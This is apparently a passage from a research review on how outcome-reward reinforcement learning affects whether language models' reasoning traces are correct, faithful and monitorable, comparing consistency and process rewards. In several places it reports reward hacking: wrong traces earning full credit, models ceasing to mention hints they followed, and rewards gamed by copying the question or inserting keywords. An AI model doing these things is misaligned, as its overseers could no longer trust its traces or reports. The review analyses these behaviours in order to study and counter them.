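The sample trace that illustrates this improvement is wrong, however. The question asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also happens to have an area of 4.5. An outcome reward gives this trace full credit. A verifier could get 4.5 from the trace without seeing the question, so the trace could pass the SR test too.

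### Evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, looked directly at whether the steps were correct. They were responding to the finding that RLVR-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up when both get many attempts. This suggested that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

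Wen and colleagues argue that Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer, gives the base model credit for lucky guesses when K is large. Answers in AIME, the competition they used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore replaced Pass@K with CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt to have both the right answer and a correct trace. For example, if two of four responses have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, drawing two of the four at random gives a Pass@2 of 83% and a CoT-Pass@2 of 50%.

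On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version, on Pass@K, but it stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was less apparent on easier problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. Among responses with right answers, the share with correct traces began to rise within the first few steps, but it rose more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

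Wen and colleagues assessed the traces with an 8-billion-parameter judge. They ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but judges can miss errors in plausible mathematics. Their measure also can't show whether the model used the trace.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju studied a third property, monitorability, in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They define it as how faithfully and informatively a trace reflects the model's internal computation. In their main test, they planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, and a second model read each response and judged whether the hint had influenced it. The score is roughly the share of influenced responses that the second model flags, multiplied by the share of other responses that it clears. If it flags 80% of the influenced responses and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72.

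They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and a small format reward with a weight of 0.1. Neither reward depended on whether the trace mentioned a hint. Monitorability usually rose quickly and then levelled off or declined slightly. The table gives average changes for the two models on a subset of the tests:

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
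|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The first column probably overstates the early rise because it uses the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the starting score even if nothing has changed. The gain also depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it considerably less monitorable on code. Instruction-following data helped more consistently, including when Xiong and colleagues added it after 600 steps of other training.

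Xiong and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) among earlier studies that found a similar pattern, in which monitorability rose early in outcome-based training and then levelled off or fell.

More monitorable models did not clearly rely more on their traces. As monitorability rose, attention to the prompt tended to increase from both the trace and the answer, while attention from the answer to the trace fell. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could mention a hint in its trace while taking the answer straight from the prompt. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses, however. In a more direct test, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace, and versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability scores were more likely to follow the new conclusion. This shows that the answer follows the trace's last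 lines, but not that it depends on the steps before them.

Disclosure can also get worse during training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with an ordinary outcome reward and tested with wrong hints. As training went on, its traces became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed.

### Why the results disagree

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wen and colleagues asked whether the steps were correct, Xiong and colleagues mainly asked whether the trace revealed a hint, and Yu and colleagues asked whether the answer depended on the trace and whether another model could follow it. The steps in the triangle trace would be marked incorrect, but the answer could still depend on them and another model could still follow them. A model can also write a correct trace for an answer it had already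 chosen. One of these properties can therefore improve while another declines.

The tasks also gave the models different reasons to reason. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this precise. Let α be the chance that a correct trace leads to a right answer, β the chance that a flawed trace does, and p the share of traces that are correct. With a large GRPO group,

expected advantage of a correct trace = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

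where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and flawed ones a negative one, so training makes correct traces more common.

Suppose half the traces are correct, and correct traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9). If flawed traces reach it 30% of the time, a correct trace has an expected advantage of +0.61. That advantage falls to +0.08 if flawed traces reach it 85% of the time, and to zero at 90%. The theorem assumes that correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance when a bias from earlier training produces the right answer. Training can then reinforce the flawed reasoning.

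The same algebra applies to whether the model uses its trace. Let α be its accuracy when it works through the steps and β its accuracy when it answers directly. Yu and colleagues' comparison of training with and without a trace gives a rough estimate of α − β. On the tasks where both measures ended low, writing a trace did not improve accuracy, so the reward did not favor continuing to use one. On the other tasks, writing a trace raised accuracy by 0.18. These figures come from separately trained models, so they are not exact values for the formula, but they fit its prediction.

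In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain why some tasks need a trace. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, a limit that scratchpads were designed to get around. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy possible within that limit. They prove that, however a model was trained, its accuracy can't stay above the ceiling if its trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content.

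One test by He and colleagues asks for the result of a long series of operations in which order matters, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers trained with GRPO or one of two similar methods got 71% to 80% right with their traces. Replacing the traces with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.4% and 1.9%, about the rate for guessing.

They also found a large effect on ordinary mathematics. Replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on AIME 2024. The accuracy of models trained with GRPO also depended on their traces, whether they were rewarded for correct answers or at random. This suggests the dependence comes mainly from task difficulty rather than the reward.

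These losses probably overstate how much the models need a trace, because the models had learned to answer after reasoning and He and colleagues suddenly made them answer after filler. A model trained to answer directly might do better, as Yu and colleagues' models did on many puzzles. The proof also doesn't rule out a model that depends completely on steps no person could follow.

Still, difficulty explains much of the pattern. Mathematics problems often need several steps in sequence, and CIR rose on the hardest MATH problems. Many of the ReasoningGym tasks were easy enough for the model to learn without a trace. The trace also mattered in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used an outcome reward to train Qwen3-4B to judge the steps of other models' solutions. The model's score on an error-finding test rose by 13.9 points when it could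 reason first and by 0.7 when it had to give its labels immediately.

Harder training problems don't always help. Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model on mathematics problems of different difficulty and got an average monitorability score of 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. The model solved the hard problems in at most half its attempts, which Xiong and colleagues suggest was too rarely for the reward to shape its reasoning. To help, a problem may have to be too hard to answer directly but easy enough to solve with a trace.

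The starting model matters too. Yu and colleagues began with models that could follow instructions but had little training in reasoning, whereas both of Xiong's models had already learned to write long traces from examples. But prior training doesn't guarantee that the trace and answer stay connected. *RFEval* (2026) compared published versions of two families of 7-billion-parameter models and found that reinforcement learning can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. Similar declines occur in models that take images. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues found that training made traces about image quality more useful, but the scores came to depend on them less. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined during training. An outcome reward doesn't ensure grounding either. In *FaithRL* (2026),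 standard GRPO didn't meaningfully raise the share of steps that the evidence supported.

### Teaching the steps first

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to show the model a few good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain its solutions as a teacher would. They then fine-tuned the model on these traces, leaving out the final answers, and trained it as before with an outcome reward. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training:

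| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples improved CIR, and 64 gave nearly all the improvement. On the matrix task, the model went back to listing the matrix after each change. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with larger sets.

Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward still depended only on the answer. The examples may have given the model a method that worked better than answering directly. If so, the outcome reward would have reinforced using it. But the traces came from a stronger model and showed how to do the tasks, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from better instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether examples would keep the trace connected to the answer on a task that the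 model can already do perfectly without a trace.

The content of the examples also matters. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), models learned chess from different kinds of data before reinforcement learning. Models trained on sequences of several moves mostly kept their reasoning connected to their choices, while a model trained only on the best move in each position often chose a move that had little to do with its trace. Reinforcement learning still made the moves stronger and reduced false statements in the traces, so neither improvement guaranteed that the trace and the move were connected.

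### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

The second remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the reward for each rollout:

total reward = outcome reward + α × SR

or

total reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

These weights are unrelated to α and β in Wen's theorem. The SR reward required calls to gpt-4o-mini during training, so they used four rollouts per prompt instead of eight. For CIR, they cut each trace at ten points rather than after every token.

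A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward raised its own measure and generally raised the other one too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. Three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 reached similar accuracy, though the model learned more slowly at first. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the SR experiment because of the cost. On tasks the model could hardly do, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither gives information about how to solve the problem.

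A weight of 1 is large enough that a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns as much as a right answer with an insufficient one. A format bonus equal to the answer reward makes up for a wrong answer in the same way. Both the added reward and a format bonus also keep shaping the trace when every answer in a group is right.

A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. If the trace begins "The shelf holds 45 books, readers borrow 18 and return 7", the verifier has enough information to work out the answer, even if no calculation follows. Yu and colleagues scored the trained models again with a stricter version, SR−, which removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. SR− also rose, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole improvement.

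The rewarded traces contained more concrete steps and calculations than before, but some of the published examples are badly wrong. In a puzzle about swapping ones and zeros, a model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with numbers in the hundreds, without showing how it calculated them, and gave 557 as the answer. A model trained with the SR reward found that both possible patterns needed ten swaps, then gave −1 as the minimum "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Such answers earn no outcome reward, but they can still earn the CIR or SR reward. CIR is high if the answer depends on the invented numbers, and SR is 1 if a verifier reaches the same answer from the bad argument both with and without the question.

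## How can a reward make the trace and the final answer agree?

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response in which the trace derives X = −11 but the answer box contains 10. The correct answer is 10, and the answer checker reads only the box, so the response earns the full outcome reward. GRPO then makes both the derivation of −11 and the switch to 10 more likely.

A model can more easily reach a right answer after a wrong trace on multiple-choice questions, because it can guess. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, trained a model on geometry problems with and without answer options. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points when the model had to write the answer, but by 5.6 when it chose from a list.

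A sound trace can also end in a wrong answer, and training then makes its good steps less likely. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO to reason about video, in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. On MMVU, a benchmark of specialist questions about videos, 18.4% of the model's responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a correct answer. Better agreement could therefore raise accuracy as well as make traces more useful to a reader.

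Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images, with an outcome reward and measured how often its traces and final answers disagreed during training. A judge extracted each trace's conclusion and compared it with the boxed answer. The two disagreed in 6% of responses after 60 training steps and 19% after 140. The rate rose from 5.9% before training to 20.4% afterwards on multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8% to 14.7% on questions with free-form answers.

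Some of these disagreements may be false alarms, because the judge could not see the images. If the options appear only in the image, a trace that describes the correct option can seem to conflict with a boxed "B". The size of the increase also varies. In another comparison in the same paper, training on the same data ended with a disagreement rate of only 8.2%.

### Asking again with the options shuffled

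Huang and colleagues call their remedy Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE). It tests each trace during training by changing the order of the answer options:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer as usual.
2. A program shuffles the options but keeps the image or video, the question and the trace the same.
3. The model answers the shuffled question from its old trace, without writing a new one.
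4. The program adds a consistency reward to the usual reward for correctness and format.

The consistency reward is 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is right, 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 if it gives two different wrong answers. The table shows the effect in a GRPO group with one response of each kind. It leaves out the rewards for format and length and assumes that a correct first answer earns 1.

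| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total reward | Advantage with ACRE | Advantage with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | +1.20 | +1.22 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.08 | +1.22 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.89 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.82 |

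If the first answer is right, a wrong second answer barely lowers the reward. ACRE differs most from an outcome reward when the first answer is wrong but the trace leads to the right answer on the second attempt. It barely discourages such a trace, which an outcome reward would strongly discourage. This suits the problem in Video-R1-7B, where most mismatches had correct reasoning and a wrong answer.

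Huang and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example traces. They then trained it on 9,200 questions with either plain GRPO or ACRE and measured two things. *Judged agreement* is the share of responses in which GPT-4o-mini found that the answer fitted the trace. *Stability* is the share in which the model kept its answer after the shuffle. On MMVU, the results were:

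| Training | Judged agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| SFT, then ACRE | 82.8% | 74.6% |

The two measures disagree about plain GRPO. Compared with SFT alone, it lowered judged agreement by 2.6 points but raised stability by 18.4.

The wording of the traces may explain this. Suppose the options for the library shelf problem are A: 27, B: 34 and C: 36, and the shuffle swaps the first two values. A trace ending "so the answer is B" and one ending "so 34 books remain" both agree with an original answer of B, but after the shuffle the first points to 27 and the second still points to 34. Huang and colleagues report that after SFT, traces often end with a letter, which would produce high agreement and low stability. GRPO may have made such endings less common and contradictions more common.

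This explanation assumes that the program compares the contents of the options. If it compared letters, a model that copied "B" from its trace would seem stable, and one that followed the contents would not. A high score would then be a bad sign, and the reward could teach the model to copy letters. Huang and colleagues define an answer as a member of the set of options, which suggests that they compare contents, but they don't say so explicitly.

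Some of the stability scores are also surprisingly low. A random shuffle of four options leaves each one in place a quarter of the time, so even a model that only repeated its earlier letter should choose the same option about 25% of the time. After SFT, the model scored 12.5% and 5.9% on two other video benchmarks. The shuffle may have been designed to move every option, or the second answers may have been unreliable for some other reason.

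Judged agreement is easier to interpret, but ACRE has only a small advantage on MMVU by this measure. People checked 50 responses from each model and found agreement in 86% after SFT, 82% after GRPO and 86% after ACRE, so GRPO and ACRE differed by two responses. The judge found a larger difference on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, with agreement of 81.3% after GRPO and 87.5% after ACRE.

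ACRE was more accurate than plain GRPO by an average of 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks. Almost three quarters of the video gain came from MMVU, which Huang and colleagues also used to choose the reward's weights, so that gain may be partly due to the selection. In a timing test, the second answer increased training time by 24%. The method works only for questions with options to shuffle.

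### Ranking the correct responses

Jia and colleagues use a reward that also works for free-form answers. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and the usual checker finds the ones with correct answers. A judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, then reads all the correct responses together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Its prompt asks it to penalise contradictions, missing justification and calculation mistakes. A program turns the tiers into rewards:

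score = (number of responses in lower tiers + ½ × number of others in the same tier) / (number of correct responses − 1)

ranking reward = score − average score of the correct responses

A correct response gets a reward of 1 plus its ranking reward, and a wrong one gets 0. If only one response is correct, its ranking reward is 0. The table shows an example group with three wrong responses and five correct ones, which the judge has sorted into tiers of two, two and one.

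| Responses | Score | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the top tier | (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 | +0.375 | 1.375 | +1.36 |
| Two in the middle tier | (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.875 | +0.45 |
| One in the bottom tier | 0 / 4 = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Three wrong | none | none | 0 | −1.13 |

With an outcome reward alone, all five correct responses would have an advantage of +0.77. With the ranking reward, the response in the bottom tier becomes less likely even though its answer is right. The response with the contradiction between −11 and 10 would probably be placed in that tier if the judge noticed the contradiction.

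The average score of the correct responses is always 0.5 when there are at least two, so a correct response earns between 0.5 and 1.5 in total. A correct response therefore always earns more than a wrong one, which the CIR and SR rewards don't guarantee at a weight of 1. GRPO can also learn from the ranking when all eight answers are right, unless the judge puts them all in the same tier.

Jia and colleagues compared this reward with three others, starting from the same model and using the same training data. One was the plain outcome reward. Another added the score of a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. The third added a score from gpt-oss-20b, which judged each response separately on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the results on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks of reasoning about images:

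| Training | Accuracy | Correct answers that conflict with the trace | Accuracy without those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared when answers that conflicted with their traces no longer counted. Ranking improved this stricter score by 7.4 points. On questions with free-form answers, ranking and the outcome reward both reached 44.7% accuracy, but ranking reduced disagreement between traces and answers from 14.7% to 2.8%.

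The process reward model kept disagreement low but hardly improved accuracy. Jia and colleagues think its scores became less useful as training made the responses less like the ones it had learned to score. It was also poorly suited to finding contradictions because, in their formula, it receives the question, the image and the trace, but not the final answer. It therefore cannot detect that a trace ending in −11 contradicts a boxed 10. Averaging the scores for all the steps also means that one bad step in a long trace lowers the average only slightly.

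Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker result from separate judge scores to inconsistency, because the judge has to place each response on an absolute scale and may apply a slightly different standard each time. To test this, they generated eight responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them four times. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with ranking. If this average includes wrong responses, the comparison favours ranking, because wrong responses always get a ranking reward of 0 and so have no variance.

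As Jia and colleagues define them, the process reward and the separate judge score also apply to wrong answers, whereas ranking gives wrong answers no credit for their traces. At their weight of 1, either can make up for a wrong answer, as the CIR and SR rewards can. Ranking may have done better because of this difference, because the judge compared responses side by side, or both. The formula for converting tiers to rewards mattered less. Across the four formulas tested, accuracy without the conflicting answers stayed between 53.2% and 54.7%.

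### Finishing the trace more than once

Another way to test a trace is to cut it short and see where new continuations lead. Wang and colleagues do this for multiple-choice questions about images. They keep the first part of a trace, add a little random noise to the image and have the model finish the response several times. The reward depends on how many different answers it gives:

consistency reward = c × (N − D) / N

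Here N is the number of new answers, D is the number of different answers among them, and c scales the reward. If four continuations all end in 34, the reward is 0.75c. If they end in 34, 34, 34 and 36, it is 0.5c, and if all four differ, it is 0. The method worked best with four continuations and the trace cut at about 80% of its length.

Wang and colleagues assume that a correct trace always leads to the correct answer, while a flawed one may lead to several answers. But a flawed trace can also lead to the same wrong answer every time, and if a trace includes an early guess, every continuation will probably repeat it. Their algorithm compares only the answers from the new continuations, leaving out the response's original answer. A response with 36 as its boxed answer could therefore earn the full consistency reward if every continuation ended in 34, although it would lose the accuracy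 reward.

Wang and colleagues emphasise an average gain of 7.7 points across six benchmarks from adding the reward to RLOO, a training method that compares each response with the average of the others. Without the reward, RLOO reached only 57.8%, below supervised fine-tuning at 58.6%. With GRPO, the reward raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.5%. This smaller gain is a better guide for developers who already use GRPO.

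Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, have a different model finish the trace. They train Qwen2.5-7B on text-only mathematics problems, cut each trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and give the question and the partial trace to Qwen2.5-3B, which does not change during training. Their transfer reward is 1 if the smaller model reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise:

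total reward = 0.1 × answer reward + format reward + 1.0 × transfer reward

These weights make the smaller model's answer count much more than the original one. Apart from format, a response with a wrong answer earns 1 if the smaller model finishes its trace correctly, while a response with a correct answer earns only 0.1 if the smaller model fails. The reward favours traces that another model can use, but it does not directly compare a trace with its own final answer.

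On the MATH-500 competition problems, average accuracy was 77.0% with the transfer reward and 76.2% with ordinary RLVR. The gap was larger when Lee and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem and took the most common answer, with accuracy of 84.2% for the transfer reward and 82.2% for ordinary RLVR. They also found that late in ordinary RLVR training, the smaller model became worse at finishing the traces while the trained model's own accuracy stayed about the same, so an outcome reward would not reveal the decline.

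The result depended on the models. When Llama-3.2-3B finished the traces instead of a Qwen model, average accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below ordinary RLVR. When Llama-3.1-8B was the model being trained, the transfer reward gave lower accuracy than RLVR on a single attempt (45.0% against 50.0%) but higher accuracy when the most common of 64 answers was used (63.4% against 59.8%). The transfer reward may therefore make answers more consistent across attempts but make each attempt less accurate.

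A reward can also use the probability of the existing answer, without generating new text. In *GRPO-CARE* (2025), a reference model reads the question and the trace, then assigns a probability to each token of the final answer. The consistency score is the average of these probabilities, so an answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.8. If the trace ends in −11 but the final answer is 10, the reference model should usually give that answer a low probability.

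The reference model is a copy of the model in training, updated slowly to keep up with changes in how that model writes. Once the score reaches a cap, there is no incentive to make the answer more certain. A response gets the bonus only if its accuracy is high and its consistency is high relative to others in its group. *GRPO-CARE* reports that this version had a consistency rate of 82.4%, and that a version using the score more continuously was slightly less accurate on the hardest level of its benchmark. Because the reference model also receives the question, it can give a correct answer a high probability even if the trace contributes nothing.

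### Checking for shared words

Some developers use simpler checks that only look for certain words. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, include one in CESAR, their method for training models to answer questions about sound. Their consistency reward adds two similarity scores, one between the trace and the answer and the other between the trace and the question with its options. They describe the similarity as the overlap in concepts, which they measure by counting shared words:

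similarity = number of shared concepts / number of concepts in the longer text

This measure can be crude. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks how many times a telephone rings, and a model trained without the consistency reward mentions "three rings" in its trace but answers "2". A count of shared words would find no overlap between "three" and either "2" or the correct answer, "3". A trace that discusses both "2" and "3" would overlap with either answer. Because the measure divides by the length of the longer text, a one-word answer can also add very little to the reward when the trace is long.

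Fan and colleagues removed the parts of their method one after another. Removing the consistency reward lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 74.6% on a 1,000-question test, a difference of six questions. The full method reached 77.1%, so most of its improvement over the model without these additions came from other parts, such as rewards for words associated with structured reasoning.

In Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), *ReFIne*, the trace has to refer back to things the model has already written. The model first restates the problem, lists the facts and makes a plan, each between its own tags. It then reasons, gives its answer and states how confident it is. Sun and colleagues taught Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters this format from examples, then trained them with GRPO and four equally weighted rewards:

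- correctness of the answer
- correct tags in the correct order
- references in the reasoning to the earlier sections
- a confidence rating that matches whether the answer is right

The reward for references only checks whether the reasoning contains the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan", and gives a third of the reward for each. The sentence "My understanding of the facts gives me a plan" would earn the full reward without using anything from the earlier sections.

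GRPO made such references much more common. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the share of the smallest model's traces that referred to the facts section rose from 16.1% to 86.4%. But a judge found that 99% of the traces used only the listed facts both before and after GRPO. The shares that followed the stated understanding of the problem and the plan also hardly changed. According to the judge, the model was already following these sections before the reward, so the extra references mainly made the connection more visible.

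Sun and colleagues do report other evidence that the sections matter. Deliberately corrupting them sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the model uses their contents. Models trained with the sections were also more likely than models trained without them to acknowledge a hint that had changed a wrong answer to a right one (93% versus 78% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500). Sun and colleagues think the facts section helps because the model lists the hint there along with the other information. This benefit may come from the format and the examples, not from a reward for mentioning section names.

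### What agreement cannot establish

A model can remove a contradiction by changing either the answer or the trace. If the response that derived −11 had boxed −11 instead of 10, its trace and answer would agree, but the answer would be wrong. If the trace had ended in 10, they would agree and the response would keep the outcome reward, even if the new steps were wrong or the model had settled on 10 before writing them. So when a model is better at finding an answer than deriving it, rewarding both correctness and agreement can teach it to write a more convincing justification.

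Shuffling the options or finishing the trace again still leaves the model with the question and any image or video, so it may solve the problem again without relying on the trace. Getting the same answer twice shows that the answer is stable, but doesn't show that it came from the trace.

Agreement also doesn't show that the steps are true. A model that finished the earlier library shelf trace with the two misread numbers would probably still reach 34. If the correct numbers appeared only in an image, a judge that read only text could not find the mistake.

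Wang and colleagues found many such errors in their own results. For each of six benchmarks, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training with their consistency reward, and compared its reasoning with published solutions. The average number of responses with flawed reasoning fell from 25.0 to 21.2 per 100. On MathVision, a set of difficult mathematics problems with images, the number fell from 64 to 56.

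## How are the intermediate steps themselves checked and rewarded?

Rewarding agreement between the steps and the answer doesn't check whether the steps are true. Process supervision gives feedback on each step as well as on the result. This requires something to check each step against, such as a human label, a program's actual state or a source document, and each of these detects different errors.

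### From human labels to automatic checks

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on the steps, using school-level word problems. Feedback on the final answer alone produced about as many correct answers and needed far fewer labels. But to get sound steps as well, they needed either feedback on the steps or a trained model that imitated it. In their best system, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier system.

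In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in competition mathematics. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.1, the product is only 0.08, although the average is 0.89. They used these scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem, not to train the model that wrote them. This method solved about 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

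Human labels are expensive, and a model trained on mathematics labels may judge other kinds of text badly. Later methods therefore use the task itself to check the steps, which costs less.

### Checking a program's variables

Program execution allows the most exact check, because an interpreter can record the value of every variable at every point. Nye and colleagues used such values as training examples. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) use them to compute a reward in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CodeThinker, trains a model to predict what a Python function returns, given its code and input.

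The model divides the function into blocks, treating each outermost loop as one block. For each block, it copies the code, writes its reasoning and lists the current values of the variables. It then gives the return value. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns this format from examples. To make the examples, Qin and colleagues run the code to get the true values, then ask a larger model to fill in only the reasoning.

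During reinforcement learning, a program compares the listed values with the true ones and stops giving credit at the first error:

step reward = 2 × (weight of the blocks before the first error / weight of all blocks)

Blocks with more branches and loops have more weight. The answer reward is 2 if the return value is right, but only for a response with the full step reward:

total reward = step reward + answer reward

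A response that breaks the required format gets 0. So does one whose blocks don't match the real program's.

This function solves the library shelf problem with the loans and returns given as lists:

```
def shelf(books, loans, returns):
    left = books - sum(loans)
    back = sum(returns)
    return left + back

shelf(45, [11, 7], [4, 3])
```

The true values are 27 for `left` and 7 for `back`, so the function returns 34. If a model adds both lists wrongly and writes 28 and 6, the errors cancel and its answer is still 34.

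Qin and colleagues compare their reward with two earlier methods. CodeReasoner rewards only a correct return value in the required format. ExecVerify gives half its reward for the return value and half for answers to separate questions about the execution, such as a variable's value or the next line to run. The table shows the reward each method would give three responses, and the advantage each response would have if the three formed a GRPO group. The figures assume that each line of the function is a block of equal weight and that ExecVerify asks five questions: one about `left`, one about `back` and three about the order of the lines, which the model answers correctly.

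| Response | CodeReasoner | ExecVerify | CodeThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left` 27, `back` 7, returns 34 | 2 (+0.71) | 2 (+1.07) | 4 (+1.40) |
| `left` 28, `back` 6, returns 34 | 2 (+0.71) | 1.6 (+0.27) | 0.5 (−0.86) |
| `left` 27, `back` 6, returns 33 | 0 (−1.41) | 0.8 (−1.34) | 1 (−0.54) |

CodeReasoner gives the response with cancelling errors the same reward as the correct one. ExecVerify gives it a smaller reward but still makes it more likely. If all five questions were about the order of the lines, ExecVerify would give it the full reward. CodeThinker makes it less likely and rewards it less than the response with the wrong answer in the last row, because the latter has one more correct block before its first error.

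In ExecVerify's format, the model answers the questions after its reasoning, along with giving the return value. It could write a bad trace and still answer the questions correctly, so the reward may not improve the trace. CodeThinker's reward applies to the values in the trace itself. This account of ExecVerify and CodeReasoner comes from Qin and colleagues, who have an interest in the comparison.

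Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 82.6% accuracy across three sets of output-prediction problems when trained with CodeThinker, compared with 79.2% with CodeReasoner and 77.4% with ExecVerify. CodeThinker's lead over CodeReasoner shrank to 0.4 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The step reward accounts for only part of the lead, because CodeThinker also changes how the model samples its responses. Four of the eight rollouts are ordinary. For the other four, the system checks the values after each block, drops the weaker partial traces and continues from copies of the best ones. Without this sampling method, accuracy was 81.5%. Removing the step reward as well lowered it to 80.6%, so a plain answer reward did almost as well once the model had learned to list its variables. Removing only the rule that withholds the answer reward after a wrong step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

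The reward changed the traces much more than the accuracy. Qin and colleagues measured the share of each trace's blocks that came before the first error, and the average rose from 14.6% to 55.1%. A fully correct trace scores 100%, so at most 55.1% of traces can have been fully correct. Since the model got 82.6% of return values right, at least a quarter of its responses must have combined a right value with a faulty block. These figures suggest that the reward does not "completely resolve the problem of reward hacking", as Qin and colleagues claim it can. Some of the faults may be mistakes in copying or dividing the code instead of wrong values.

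The reward also ignores the reasoning text and checks a loop only after its last pass. In one of the paper's examples, a loop doubles a number from 1 until it reaches 16. A model could write the wrong number for every earlier pass and still get full credit as long as it listed 16 at the end.

### Checking steps against documents

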